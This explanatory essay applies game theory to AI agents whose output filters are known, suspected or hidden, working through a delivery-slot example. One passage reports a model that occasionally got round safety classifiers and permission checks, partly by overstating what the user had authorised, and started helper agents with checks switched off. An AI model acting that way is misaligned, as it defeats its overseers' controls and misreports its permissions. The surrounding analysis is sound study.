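# When AI Agents Know, or Do Not Know, Each Other's Output Filters

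## What an output filter is and what it means to know about one

An output filter is a component that blocks some of an AI agent's messages or actions before they take effect. An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or firm, such as writing messages, operating software and making bookings. When two agents deal with each other, a filter on one affects both, because it changes what the filtered agent can do and what the other can expect. The size of the effect depends on who knows about the filter. Most of the tools for analyzing this come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on several parties' choices. Most of that theory predates AI agents, and few experiments have tested it on them.

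Suppose a bakery and a florist share a loading bay. Each has an AI agent that books its deliveries, and both agents want the nine o'clock morning slot. The bakery's agent can ask for nine, offer a swap or settle for eleven. It may not be able to insist on nine o'clock or nothing, because the firm that runs it may have installed a filter that blocks such messages, perhaps after customers complained about a pushy assistant. The florist's agent, the counterpart here, sees only the messages that arrive.

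If the filter forbids insisting, insisting is a barred move for the bakery's agent, even if the agent never tries it. If the agent writes an insistent message and the filter stops it, that message is a blocked move. A filter's configuration is the full set of outputs it bars in one deployment.

### Classifiers, masks and trained refusals

The simplest filter is a rule, a few lines of code that search every outgoing message for certain phrases and hold back any message that contains them. A classifier instead uses a trained model to score a message or a whole conversation, and blocks it if the score is above some threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage classifier. First, a probe, a small detector that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it works, screens all traffic for signs of cybersecurity content.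 Anything the probe flags goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. If it does, on most interfaces an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the request instead, so the person or agent at the other end still gets a reply and may not notice the block.

An action mask works earlier, before the agent chooses a move. Many agents choose by giving each possible move a probability and drawing one at random. The mask sets the probability of every barred move to zero and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one. Suppose the bakery's agent would insist with probability 0.5, ask politely with 0.3 and settle for eleven with 0.2. With insisting masked, it asks politely with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and settles with 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Under a mask, barred moves are never blocked, because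 the agent cannot attempt them. The log therefore contains no failed attempts, and the counterpart sees no pause or odd substitute reply.

A trained refusal comes from the model itself, which the developer has adjusted through examples and feedback until it tends to decline certain requests. It is therefore not an output filter as defined above, and it remains when the filter is removed. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without the added classifiers, the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. An outside observer may be unable to tell a trained refusal from the effect of a filter, because a refusal, meaning any visible reply that declines a request, can come from the model's training, from a filter, or from an agent that could have agreed but preferred not to.

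Real filters almost always stop a barred move, but game theorists usually treat such a move as impossible. In its internal monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. For most purposes, a filter that fails this rarely can be treated as if it never fails, but not in an argument that depends on a move having a probability of exactly zero.

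### How deployments differ

One model can run with different output filters, so an agent may not know which one its counterpart has. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable, the version for general use, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its safeguards redirect requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to weaker models. Mythos is available only to vetted users, and its safeguards vary among them. Life scientists on one access programme get looser safeguards for biology, while all the others stay in force.

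Models with the same weights can behave differently if their output filters differ. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on. Someone who knew everything about their shared weights but nothing about the filter would have predicted the same behaviour from both.

Configurations also change over time. In November 2026, Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model under two sets of safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. By Anthropic's own assessment, the protection is as robust as before. But because blocks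 fell so much, a counterpart still relying at the end of November on what it had learned about Fable in September would have been wrong about many requests.

OpenAI combines filters with training. Its general model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses some cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI acknowledged in passing when it described a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, as stronger than Astra even where Astra does not refuse (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to vetted customers on the higher tier of its security programme, Daybreak, which it had split into two tiers in August (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). OpenAI trained the model further for authorised security research rather than simply removing Astra's filter, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI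 Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's permissions. The same request can therefore be allowed for one customer and blocked for another.

Customers set part of the configuration themselves. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Gemini API, which rent models to firms, have for some years offered strictness settings for categories such as hateful or violent content, so two firms can run the same model at different levels of strictness. With Fable 5.2, customers can also choose what happens after a block. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's own applications automatically pass a flagged request to an older model, but firms that build on the API must configure that fallback themselves.

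The florist's agent can see none of this in a message about a loading bay. It receives text, which need not name the model behind it and will hardly ever include the customer's settings or access programme. Some restrictions may be hidden even from the filtered agent's own user. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model card for Fable 5, the June predecessor of Fable 5.1, described a limit users could not see, under which the system quietly made answers to requests about building frontier language models less effective, without another model taking over. The report is second-hand, and a measure that weakens an answer without stopping it is a borderline case of a filter. For the successor, Fable 5.2, Help Net Security describes a different kind of measure, in which Anthropic held back certain AI-research skills during training.

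Developers' documents are of limited use to a counterpart. They cover cybersecurity and biology, where the developer fears misuse. A rule against pushy bargaining would more likely come from the firm that deploys the agent, and that firm may never publish it. The documents also describe categories, which differ somewhat from what a classifier actually blocks. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will still block some harmless requests. So even a filter's owner, which knows what it intended to block, knows only roughly what the filter blocks in practice.

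### Private, mutual and common knowledge

An AI agent knows something, as the word is used here, if its instructions or records give it the information in a form that its choices can depend on. A model can run behind a classifier without having any information about it, so it is safer to speak of what the bakery's side knows, meaning the agent together with the firm that runs it. Where the difference between what the agent knows and what the firm knows matters, it has to be stated.

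Knowledge is also stronger than suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes hard information, which is true and cannot be overturned by later news, from soft information, which may be false and open to revision by a player. Knowing the filter means having hard information. If a florist's agent merely thinks that a filter is likely, it has soft information, which is best expressed as a probability.

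Suppose the filter exists and bars insisting. If only the bakery's side knows this, it is private knowledge. The florist's agent may then not know that such filters exist, or it may only suspect that there is one.

Suppose the florist's side learns about the bakery's settings, perhaps because a technician who works for both shops mentions them. Both sides now know the fact, so it is mutual knowledge. But the bakery's side does not know about that conversation and still assumes that the florist's side is unaware of the settings. If the bakery's side later finds out about the conversation, and the florist's side does not realise this, then the bakery's side knows that the florist's side knows, but the florist's side does not know that the bakery's side knows this. Each further discovery can add a layer of knowledge in the same way and leave another one missing.

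Common knowledge of a filter means that both sides know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. No finite chain of private discoveries can produce common knowledge, but a public event can produce it at once. For example, the loading bay's booking page might show both agents a notice that the bakery's agent cannot insist, and each agent might know that the other must read the page before it can book. In symbols, let $F$ stand for the fact and $EF$ for "everyone knows $F$". Mutual knowledge is $EF$, while common knowledge is $EF$, $EEF$, $EEEF$ and so on without end. The same levels apply to the absence of a filter, since an agent that is free to insist may face a counterpart that does not know this.

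### Payoffs, equilibrium and Bayes' rule

A game, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a number for each player that ranks the possible outcomes. That number is the payoff. It measures how good an outcome is for the player, counting whatever the player's goals include, and it need not be money. To turn the loading bay into a game, let each agent either insist or yield, with both choosing before they see the other's choice, and leave the filter aside for the moment. The nine o'clock slot is worth 4 and the eleven o'clock slot is worth 2. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gets nine. If both yield, the bay tosses a coin, which is worth 3 to each on average. If both insist, the booking window closes with nothing settled and both get 0. The bakery's payoff comes first in each cell:

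| | Florist insists | Florist yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Bakery yields** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the florist insists, the bakery's best response is to yield, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. If the florist yields, the bakery's best response is to insist, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The same is true for the florist with the roles reversed. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither would gain by changing its own action alone. This game has two equilibria in which the agents choose without randomizing, and in each, one agent insists while the other yields. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, although it looks the fairest, because either agent could gain by insisting instead.

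The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where the players randomise. If the florist insists with probability $p$, the bakery can expect $4(1-p)$ from insisting and $2p + 3(1-p) = 3 - p$ from yielding. The two are equal at $p = 1/3$, and when each agent insists a third of the time, neither has a reason to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether players really randomise or whether the probabilities only describe an opponent's uncertainty. The first reading fits an agent that draws its moves at random from a list of probabilities better than it fits people.

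The payoffs do not determine which agent gives way, because each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. What the florist's agent should expect depends partly on whether the bakery's agent can insist. Uncertainty about which actions are available to another player is a form of incomplete information, which game theorists model by giving that player a hidden type.

Expectations also shift as messages come in, and Bayes' rule says by how much. It takes the probability that someone gave to a claim beforehand, the prior, and combines it with how likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose that the florist's side believes 20 in every 100 agents like the bakery's have a filter against insisting. It also believes that agents without the filter insist in half of their opening messages. The bakery's agent opens politely. Out of 100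 such agents, all 20 filtered ones would have opened politely, and so would 40 of the 80 unfiltered ones. That makes 60 polite openings, 20 of them from filtered agents, and the probability of a filter rises from 20% to 20/60, or about 33%. As a formula, with $F$ for the filter and $m$ for the polite message:

$$P(F \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(m \mid F)\,P(F) + P(m \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)} = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.33$$

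The answer depends heavily on the florist's guess about how often agents without a filter insist. If they insist in nine openings out of ten, only 8 of the 80 would have been polite, and the same polite message raises the probability of a filter to 20/28, or about 71%.

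## Treating a filter as a hidden type in a game

The 20% in the florist's calculation is a probability about what kind of agent is on the other side. Game theorists call such a kind a type. To work out how the florist's agent should act given that 20%, they would model the filter as the bakery's type.

### The model, step by step

The full action set $A$ contains everything the bakery's agent could do without a filter. In the delivery game, these actions are insisting and yielding. A type $t$ is the part of $A$ that the filter lets through, so the free type is {insist, yield} and the filtered type is {yield}. An empty type would leave the agent with no move, so if a filter can silence an agent altogether, the modeller adds "send nothing" to $A$ and allows it for every type.

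The florist's side then needs a prior $P(t)$ over the types, here 0.2 for the filtered type and 0.8 for the free type. Larger action sets make this prior harder to choose. Ten kinds of message have 1,023 non-empty subsets, too many to give each a sensible probability, so in practice a modeller keeps only the few configurations that firms might use.

A strategy gives the probability $\sigma(a \mid t)$ that type $t$ takes action $a$, which is zero whenever $a$ is not in $t$. A Bayesian equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium to games with types. Each type of bakery plays a best response to the florist's strategy using only its permitted actions, and the florist maximizes its average payoff over the bakery's types, weighted by the prior. Cheng and Li (2021), in *Matrix Expression of Bayesian Game*, use a definition of this form, in which each type has its own permitted actions, the prior is common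 knowledge and each player's type is private.

Suppose everyone knows that the florist's agent is free to insist. The filtered bakery can only yield. If the free bakery insists with probability $r$, the florist meets an insistent bakery with probability $x = 0.8r$. As in the game without a filter, insisting is the florist's better choice when $x$ is below 1/3. There are three equilibria:

| Free bakery insists | Florist insists | Payoff to free bakery | Payoff to filtered bakery | Payoff to florist |
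|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Never | Always | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 times in 12 | 1 time in 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

In the top row, the filtered bakery gets a coin toss for the nine o'clock slot only because the florist cannot tell whether the bakery is filtered.

The prior also determines which equilibria exist. If the bakery's agent has a filter with probability $q$, it insists with probability at most $1-q$. When $q$ is above 2/3, this is less than 1/3, so the florist's agent insists whatever a free bakery plans, and a free bakery that understands this yields. The polite opening that raised the probability of a filter to 71% would lead to this outcome if both sides knew the new figure, but the one that raised it only to 33% would not.

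If both agents have hidden types, one agent's type can be evidence about the other's. In an example from Cheng and Li, a player of one type assigns probability 0.75 to facing a certain type of opponent, while a player of the other type assigns it 1/3. Filters are likely to be linked in this way when two firms rent their agents from the same supplier and keep the default settings. A florist's agent that knew its own filter could then guess the bakery agent's filter more accurately.

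Cheng and Li also distinguish types that nature assigns from types that a player picks on entering the game. A filter can be either. If a supplier set it years ago for all its customers, the florist can treat the bakery's type as a matter of luck. If the bakery chose it last week with the florist in mind, that choice was a move in the game, and the florist's prior may be badly wrong if it is based on how common such filters are.

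### Harsanyi's reduction

The economist John Harsanyi introduced types to escape an infinite regress. The bakery's best choice depends on what it expects the florist to believe about the filter, what it expects the florist to believe about the bakery's own beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this sequence of beliefs with a single lottery. Chance draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that all players know, and each player sees only its own type. One can also picture the bakery's agent as a random pick from a large population of agents, 20% of them filtered. Either way, the players know the rules of the game and lack only each other's types, so ordinary game theory applies.

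Harsanyi lists three things that players may not know about a game: the physical outcome of a combination of strategies, how much some player values an outcome, and which strategies some player has. A hidden filter seems to belong to the third kind, though Harsanyi points out that the classification can depend on how one defines a strategy. His example is an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. If a strategy means firing a certain share of the guns, the army knows the enemy's strategies but not the damage they would do. If it means firing a certain number of guns, the army does not know which strategies the enemy has.

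A modeller faces the same choice with filters. If the action is defined as delivering an insistent message, a filtered agent does not have that action. This definition suits an action mask, which prevents the agent from even trying. If the action is defined as trying to send the message, every agent has it, but a filtered agent's attempt has a different outcome. This definition suits a classifier that substitutes another reply, and it is necessary whenever a blocked attempt lowers the agent's payoff or leaves a trace.

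Harsanyi then turns missing strategies into bad payoffs. That a player cannot use a strategy is equivalent, he argues, to the player being able to use it but never doing so, because it would always bring an extremely low payoff. For the filtered bakery, that means keeping the option to insist and setting the bakery's own payoff from it to, say, −100:

| | Florist insists | Florist yields |
|---|---|---|
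| **Filtered bakery insists** | −100, 0 | −100, 2 |
| **Filtered bakery yields** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Yielding is now better for the filtered bakery whatever the florist does, and the three equilibria are the same as before. The game is simpler because all players can work with one list of strategies, and only payoffs remain hidden. Cheng and Li use the same device with a payoff of minus infinity. They give it to every player when anyone takes a barred action, whereas Harsanyi lowers only the payoff of the player who lacks the action.

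Harsanyi's types include what a player believes as well as what it can do and wants, so they can represent some of the layers of knowledge that separate private from common knowledge. For example, the florist can have one type that heard about the filter from the technician and another that did not, and the bakery's side has a prior over the two. Harsanyi counts this, too, as uncertainty about strategies, because only an informed florist can follow the plan "insist if there is a filter, otherwise yield".

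### A terrible move and an impossible one

The reduction works as long as players avoid moves that are terrible for them and expect each other to do the same. Stuart and Hu (2002), in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, object that it therefore appears to depend on common belief in rationality. A player is rational here if it does what is best for it given its beliefs. Common belief in rationality means that each player believes the other is rational, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. Stuart and Hu show that without this common belief, conclusions that hold in the original game may not hold in the transformed one.

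Suppose both sides in the delivery game know for certain that the bakery's agent has the filter. If insisting is simply missing from the bakery's options, the florist's agent can safely insist and get 4 instead of 3. In the version with −100, however, insisting is still an option, and a florist's agent with a low opinion of the bakery's agent may fear that it will insist anyway. If the florist's agent puts the chance of that at 40%, insisting is worth 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 to it and yielding is worth 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, so it yields and gives up the better slot, even though the filter would have stopped the bakery's agent from insisting. With Cheng and Li's minus infinity, the same doubt would leave the florist's agent with no basis for choosing, because both of its options would be worth minus infinity.

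Common belief in rationality is a much stronger assumption than rationality alone. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, uses a game in which Ann and Bob take turns to stop or pass. If Ann stops at once, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If Bob stops next, she gets 1 and he gets 4. If Ann stops on her second turn, she gets 4 and he gets 3, and if nobody stops, she gets 3 and he gets 6. If we reason back from the end, Ann would stop on her second turn, so Bob would stop before that, so Ann should stop at once. But if Ann thinks that Bob sees a 50% chance of her passing on her second turn, she expects him to pass, because his expected payoff from passing would be 4.5, more than the 4 he gets by stopping. She therefore passes on her first turn. Ann and Bob can both be rational here, and each can believe that the other is, but Ann does not believe that Bob is sure she is rational.

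Such doubts are at least as reasonable about AI agents as about people, because an agent that samples its messages from a probability distribution will sometimes produce a bad one.

Stuart and Hu's repair uses belief systems, which Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published in 1995. In Brandenburger's account, a player's type specifies its beliefs about what the others will do and what types they are. A state of the world fixes every player's strategy and type, and players may be mistaken or irrational. According to Stuart and Hu, this framework lets the transformation keep the original game's implications even without common belief in rationality. At the loading bay, the aim would be to describe the game so that nobody assigns any probability to a filtered bakery insisting. However low its opinion of the bakery's agent, the florist would then have no reason to fear an insistent message.

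This matters for filters because a filter works regardless of what the agent wants. It stops an insistent message whether the agent is confused, badly instructed, or correct that insisting would benefit it. Removing the action from the agent's set describes this directly. A low payoff better describes a trained refusal, which may fail when the model meets an unusual request. If a florist's agent knows that the bakery's agent never insists, but not why, it does not know which of the two games it is in. The difference would matter only if the bakery's agent made a mistake. Neither version quite fits a classifier that misses some messages, and the modeller can write the miss rate into the game instead.

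### An agent that does not know its own filter

Harsanyi assumes that all players know their own types. In his model this is nearly true by definition, because a type consists of the player's own information. The assumption can fail when a type means a filter configuration, because an agent may know nothing about its own filter. The counterpart may know more about it than the agent does, for example if the technician talked to the florist's side and nobody briefed the bakery's agent. Harsanyi's notation can represent this case, because it lets one player know facts about another player's payoffs that the other does not know, and it averages over facts that no player knows.

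When an agent doesn't know whether it has a filter, its best choice depends on what happens after a block. Suppose the bakery's agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a filter, and it expects the florist to yield. If the filter replaces an insistent message with a polite one without a penalty, trying to insist is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8, compared with 3 for yielding. The agent loses nothing by trying, so it should act as if it had no filter. But if a block means that no message goes out and the bakery gets no slot, with a payoff of 0, trying is worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. That is still better than yielding, but yielding becomes better if the agent thinks a filter is more than 25% likely, so an unfiltered agent that wrongly suspects a filter can end up as polite as a filtered one.

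The agent learns about the filter from a block only if it can see the block. When an older model answers in its place and nothing in the agent's records shows this, the agent may carry on as if its own message had arrived. A message that gets through is good evidence against a filter but not proof, because classifiers miss some messages. If a classifier would catch 90% of insistent messages, one message that passes lowers the agent's estimate of the chance of a filter from 20% to 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. Under a mask, the agent never attempts the barred move, so it gets neither kind of evidence.

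An agent that learns of its filter midway also has to change its plan, since it can no longer complete a strategy that ends with insisting. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, describe the opposite case, in which a player discovers during play that it has moves it did not know about. They note that such a player cannot write a program for the whole game at the start. An agent with an unknown filter could write one, but might be unable to carry out some of the instructions.

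An equilibrium can hold even when players do not know their own types. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) studies repeated games in which two players can cooperate, although each would gain in the short run by cheating. Neither knows how patient the other is, meaning how much the other cares about future payoffs. Maor found conditions under which they can sustain cooperation, mainly that each cooperates only if it is patient enough and sufficiently confident that the other will cooperate. Similar conditions are still sufficient, but no longer necessary, when players also do not know their own patience. The parallel with filters is loose, because misjudging one's own patience does not make a move fail.

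### A counterpart that has never considered a filter

So far the florist has always had a prior, but the florist's agent may have none, because its picture of the game does not include filters. Game theorists call this unawareness. At first, an unaware agent behaves like one that is certain there is no filter, but the two respond differently to surprises. If an agent's prior is zero, Bayes' rule keeps the probability at zero after any message that a free agent might also have sent. An unaware agent has no probability to update. If something odd brings filters to its attention, it first has to add them to its picture of the game, and Bayes' rule does not determine their starting probability.

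Economists usually take awareness to mean being able to conceive of something. Most current language models are surely aware of filters in that sense, since they have probably read a great deal about them. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) mentions another, computational sense, with chess as the example. Someone who knows all the rules of chess still leaves most possible lines of play out of the calculation. An agent can likewise know what filters are and never consider one when it books a delivery.

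A hypergame is a model for players who see different games. Bennett introduced the idea in 1977. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) represents a hypergame as $H = (N, \{G_i\}_{i \in N})$, where $N$ is the set of players and $G_i$ is the game as player $i$ sees it, with its own list of players, actions and preferences. The survey gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which one agent does not recognise scissors as an available action. The hypergame literature uses the term "strategic surprise" for outcomes that such an agent did not expect.

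At the loading bay, the bakery sees a game in which it can only yield, while the florist sees one in which both can insist. If the florist's agent expects the bakery to insist, it yields. Both then yield and a coin toss decides who uses the bay, although both yielding is not an equilibrium in either game. The version of Nash equilibrium that Trencsenyi and colleagues give for hypergames accepts only combinations that are equilibria in every player's perceived game, so it would instead predict that the bakery yields and the florist insists. It can therefore fail when one side acts on a false belief about the game, which is the kind of situation hypergames are meant to describe.

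The survey calls this a first-level hypergame if neither side realises that the pictures differ. It becomes second-level if, say, the bakery's side knows that the florist's agent still expects insistence. Halpern and Rêgo's generalised Nash equilibrium instead gives a player a separate strategy for each game the player might at some point take to be the real one. Each strategy must be a best response within its own game. Every game with awareness has at least one such equilibrium, according to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*.

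One could instead model the unaware florist as a Bayesian player with a suitable prior. Feinberg shows that games with unawareness can be translated into games of incomplete information, but the Bayesian equilibrium of the translated game makes broader predictions than his extended Nash equilibrium. Kulkarni and Fu (2021), in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, raise a more basic difficulty. In a Bayesian game the set of possible types is common knowledge, but an unaware player does not know that set. A small prior on a filter is therefore a good model of a florist that has thought about filters and finds them unlikely, but a poor model of one that has not thought about them.

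### Hidden bars and hidden extra actions

Most work on unawareness concerns players with secret moves. In Kulkarni and Fu's game, the first player has private actions that the second player does not know about until the first player uses them. In the terms of Trencsenyi and colleagues, the second player underperceives the first player's actions, because it is unaware of some of them. A hidden filter causes the opposite error, in which the florist's agent overperceives the bakery's actions because it counts an action that the bakery does not have.

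Players can also make both mistakes about themselves. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) has an example of the first, in which dishonest companies count on customers not knowing that they can complain.

| | Picture leaves out an available move | Picture includes a barred move |
|---|---|---|
| **About oneself** | A customer who does not know that complaining is possible | A bakery's agent that does not know about its filter |
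| **About the other player** | An army facing a weapon it has never heard of | A florist's agent that wrongly thinks the bakery's agent can insist |

Results about hidden moves do not automatically carry over to hidden filters, because a player reveals a hidden move by using it, while a filtered agent can act for a long time without revealing its filter. In an example from *Self-confirming Games* (2017), one player knows of only two of the other's three actions, and the third is the best one for the other player. The other player takes it, after which both are aware of all three actions and any later round is a different game. The florist, however, may receive polite messages from a filtered agent for months and still believe the agent is free, since each message could have come from a free agent that happened to be polite.

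In another respect, a hidden filter is easier to deal with than a secret extra move. A filter can only remove actions from a list, and the florist's agent may already know the whole list. If it learns that the bakery's agent has some restriction, but not which one, it can still assign prior probabilities to the possible subsets. With a secret extra move, it may have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* gives the example of an army that believes the enemy has some new technology but has no idea what it is.

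A filter also reverses what a counterpart can infer from one discovery. Kulkarni and Fu imagine a player who is thought to be able to jump one or two stairs at a time and then jumps five, so the opponent can infer that three and four are possible as well. With a filter, the counterpart reasons from weaker moves to stronger ones. If the florist's agent learns that the bakery's agent is barred from making even a mild demand, it can reasonably guess that harsher demands are barred as well.

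## How play changes when a barred move is known, suspected or secret

In the delivery game, the filtered bakery could do well only because the florist might have been facing a free one. If the filter had barred yielding instead, the same uncertainty would have worked against the bakery. To compare the two filters, it helps to make giving way more costly. Suppose the later slot has moved to the afternoon and is now worth only 1. If both agents yield, they no longer toss a coin but share the bay at nine, which is worth 3 to each:

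| | Florist insists | Florist yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Bakery yields** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

By the same calculation as before, insisting is now better when the other agent insists with probability below 1/2, rather than below 1/3. Without filters, the game still has three equilibria, but in the mixed one each agent now insists half the time and gets an average payoff of 2.

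Now suppose the florist initially believes with probability $p$ that the bakery's agent has a filter, and both sides know that the florist's agent has none.

### A bar on insisting

If the florist knows that the bakery cannot insist, the florist gets 4 by insisting and 3 by yielding. It therefore insists, and the bakery gets 1. Whether the bakery knows that the florist knows doesn't matter, because the filter leaves the bakery only one move.

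If the filter is private, the florist has to allow for a free bakery, which insists with some probability $r$. The florist then meets an insistent bakery with probability $x = (1-p)r$. Suppose the free bakery always insists. By insisting too, the florist gets 4 from a filtered bakery and 0 from a free one, or $4p$ on average. By yielding, it gets $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Yielding is better as long as $p$ is below 1/2, so there is an equilibrium in which the florist yields and the filtered bakery gets 3. It is one of three:

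| Free bakery insists | Florist insists | Filtered bakery gets | Free bakery gets | Florist gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 3 | 4 | $1 + 2p$ |
| Never | Always | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| With probability $\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$ | Half the time | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the free bakery insists just often enough to bring $x$ to 1/2, which leaves the florist indifferent. With a prior of 20%, it insists 62.5% of the time. As in the coin-toss version, only the middle row remains when the prior is high, here above 1/2. At a prior of exactly 1/2, the free bakery can always insist while the florist insists with any probability up to 1/2.

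Secrecy can raise the filtered bakery's payoff from 1 to 2 or 3, and never lowers it. Below the threshold, the bakery's payoffs don't depend on $p$. A florist that has never thought about filters, and so behaves as if $p$ were zero, need not treat the bakery any better than one that puts the chance of a filter at 40%. Above the threshold, suspicion hurts the filtered bakery as much as knowledge does. It also hurts a free bakery, which gets 1 because the florist wrongly suspects a filter. It may not take much to reach the threshold. If free agents insist in half of their opening messages, as in the earlier example, two polite openings raise a prior of 20% to 1/2, and a third raises it further.

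### A bar on yielding

If the florist knows the bakery cannot yield, it can get 0 by insisting or 1 by yielding. So it yields, and the bakery gets 4, the best payoff in the game.

If the filter is private, the florist meets an insistent bakery with probability $x = p + (1-p)r$, because the filtered bakery always insists. Suppose the free bakery always yields. Insisting then gives the florist $4(1-p)$ and yielding gives it $p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$, so insisting is better as long as $p$ is below 1/2. The free bakery is right to yield to an insistent florist, since 1 is more than 0. The filtered bakery cannot, and gets 0. These are the equilibria for $p$ below 1/2:

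| Free bakery insists | Florist insists | Filtered bakery gets | Free bakery gets | Florist gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always | 0 | 1 | $4(1-p)$ |
| Always | Never | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| With probability $\frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}$ | Half the time | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When $p$ is above 1/2, the florist yields regardless of what a free bakery plans, so only the middle row applies. Secrecy can therefore lower the filtered bakery's payoff by up to 4 and never raises it, but strong suspicion helps it as much as knowledge does. A free bakery then also gets 4 because other agents have the filter.

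### A bar on retaliation

A move can affect play even if nobody ever makes it. Suppose the two firms have agreed to split the bay in half. Each morning, each agent either keeps to its own half or takes part of the other's. If both keep to the agreement, each gets 3, and if both encroach, each gets 1. If only one encroaches, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. On any single day, each agent does better by encroaching, whatever the other does, but both prefer keeping the agreement to both encroaching.

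The firms meet every day, and each values a payoff tomorrow at 0.9 times the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.9). A bakery without a filter plays grim trigger, which means it keeps to the agreement until the florist breaks it, then encroaches every day. A filter that bars encroaching removes this punishment, so the filtered bakery keeps to its half even after the florist breaks the agreement.

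A florist that always keeps to the agreement gets 3 a day from either bakery, worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ in total. If it starts to encroach against a free bakery, it gets 5 on the first day and 1 a day after that, or $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$. Against a filtered bakery, it gets 5 every day, or 50. Cooperation is worth at least as much to the florist as encroaching if

$$30 \ge 50p + 14(1-p) = 14 + 36p, \qquad \text{so } p \le \tfrac{16}{36} = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

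The florist therefore cooperates only if it thinks the chance that the bakery has the filter is about 44% or less. If it knows the bakery has the filter, it encroaches every day and the bakery gets 0 instead of 3. The florist's estimate never changes while both keep to the agreement, because a bakery with the filter and one without it behave the same until they have a reason to retaliate.

Write $T$ for the payoff from encroaching alone, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual encroachment and $\delta$ for the discount factor. The threshold is then

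$$p^* = 1 - \frac{T-R}{\delta(T-P)}.$$

With the payoffs above, the threshold is close to 1/2 for a very patient florist and falls to zero at a discount factor of 0.5, where even a slight suspicion ends cooperation. A milder punishment than grim trigger would also lower the threshold. Secrecy does not guarantee cooperation. In another equilibrium, the florist and a free bakery both encroach from the start because each expects the other to. A filtered bakery gets 0 in that equilibrium, even though the florist does not know about the filter.

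### A bar on a move the agent would never use

Suppose the bakery's agent could also cancel its own delivery, which would give the bakery −1 whatever the florist did. Yielding always gives it at least 1, so cancelling is strictly dominated, meaning that another option is better whatever the counterpart does. A filter that bars cancelling therefore changes none of the equilibria, whether the florist knows about the filter, suspects it or is unaware of it.

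Cancelling is never a best response, so every equilibrium of the game with cancelling remains an equilibrium when the filter removes that option. The filter also creates no new equilibria. In any equilibrium without the option to cancel, the bakery does at least as well as it would by yielding, and yielding is better than cancelling, so restoring the option gives it no reason to change.

The argument assumes that the florist trusts the bakery's agent to avoid dominated moves. If the florist lacks that trust, as in Stuart and Hu's objection to Harsanyi's reduction, it may behave differently once it learns that the agent cannot make those moves.

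A move that is dominated on a single day can still be useful over the whole game. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping to the agreement is strictly dominated if the firms meet only once, so a filter that bars it changes nothing. If they meet every day, the same filter, when known, makes cooperation impossible.

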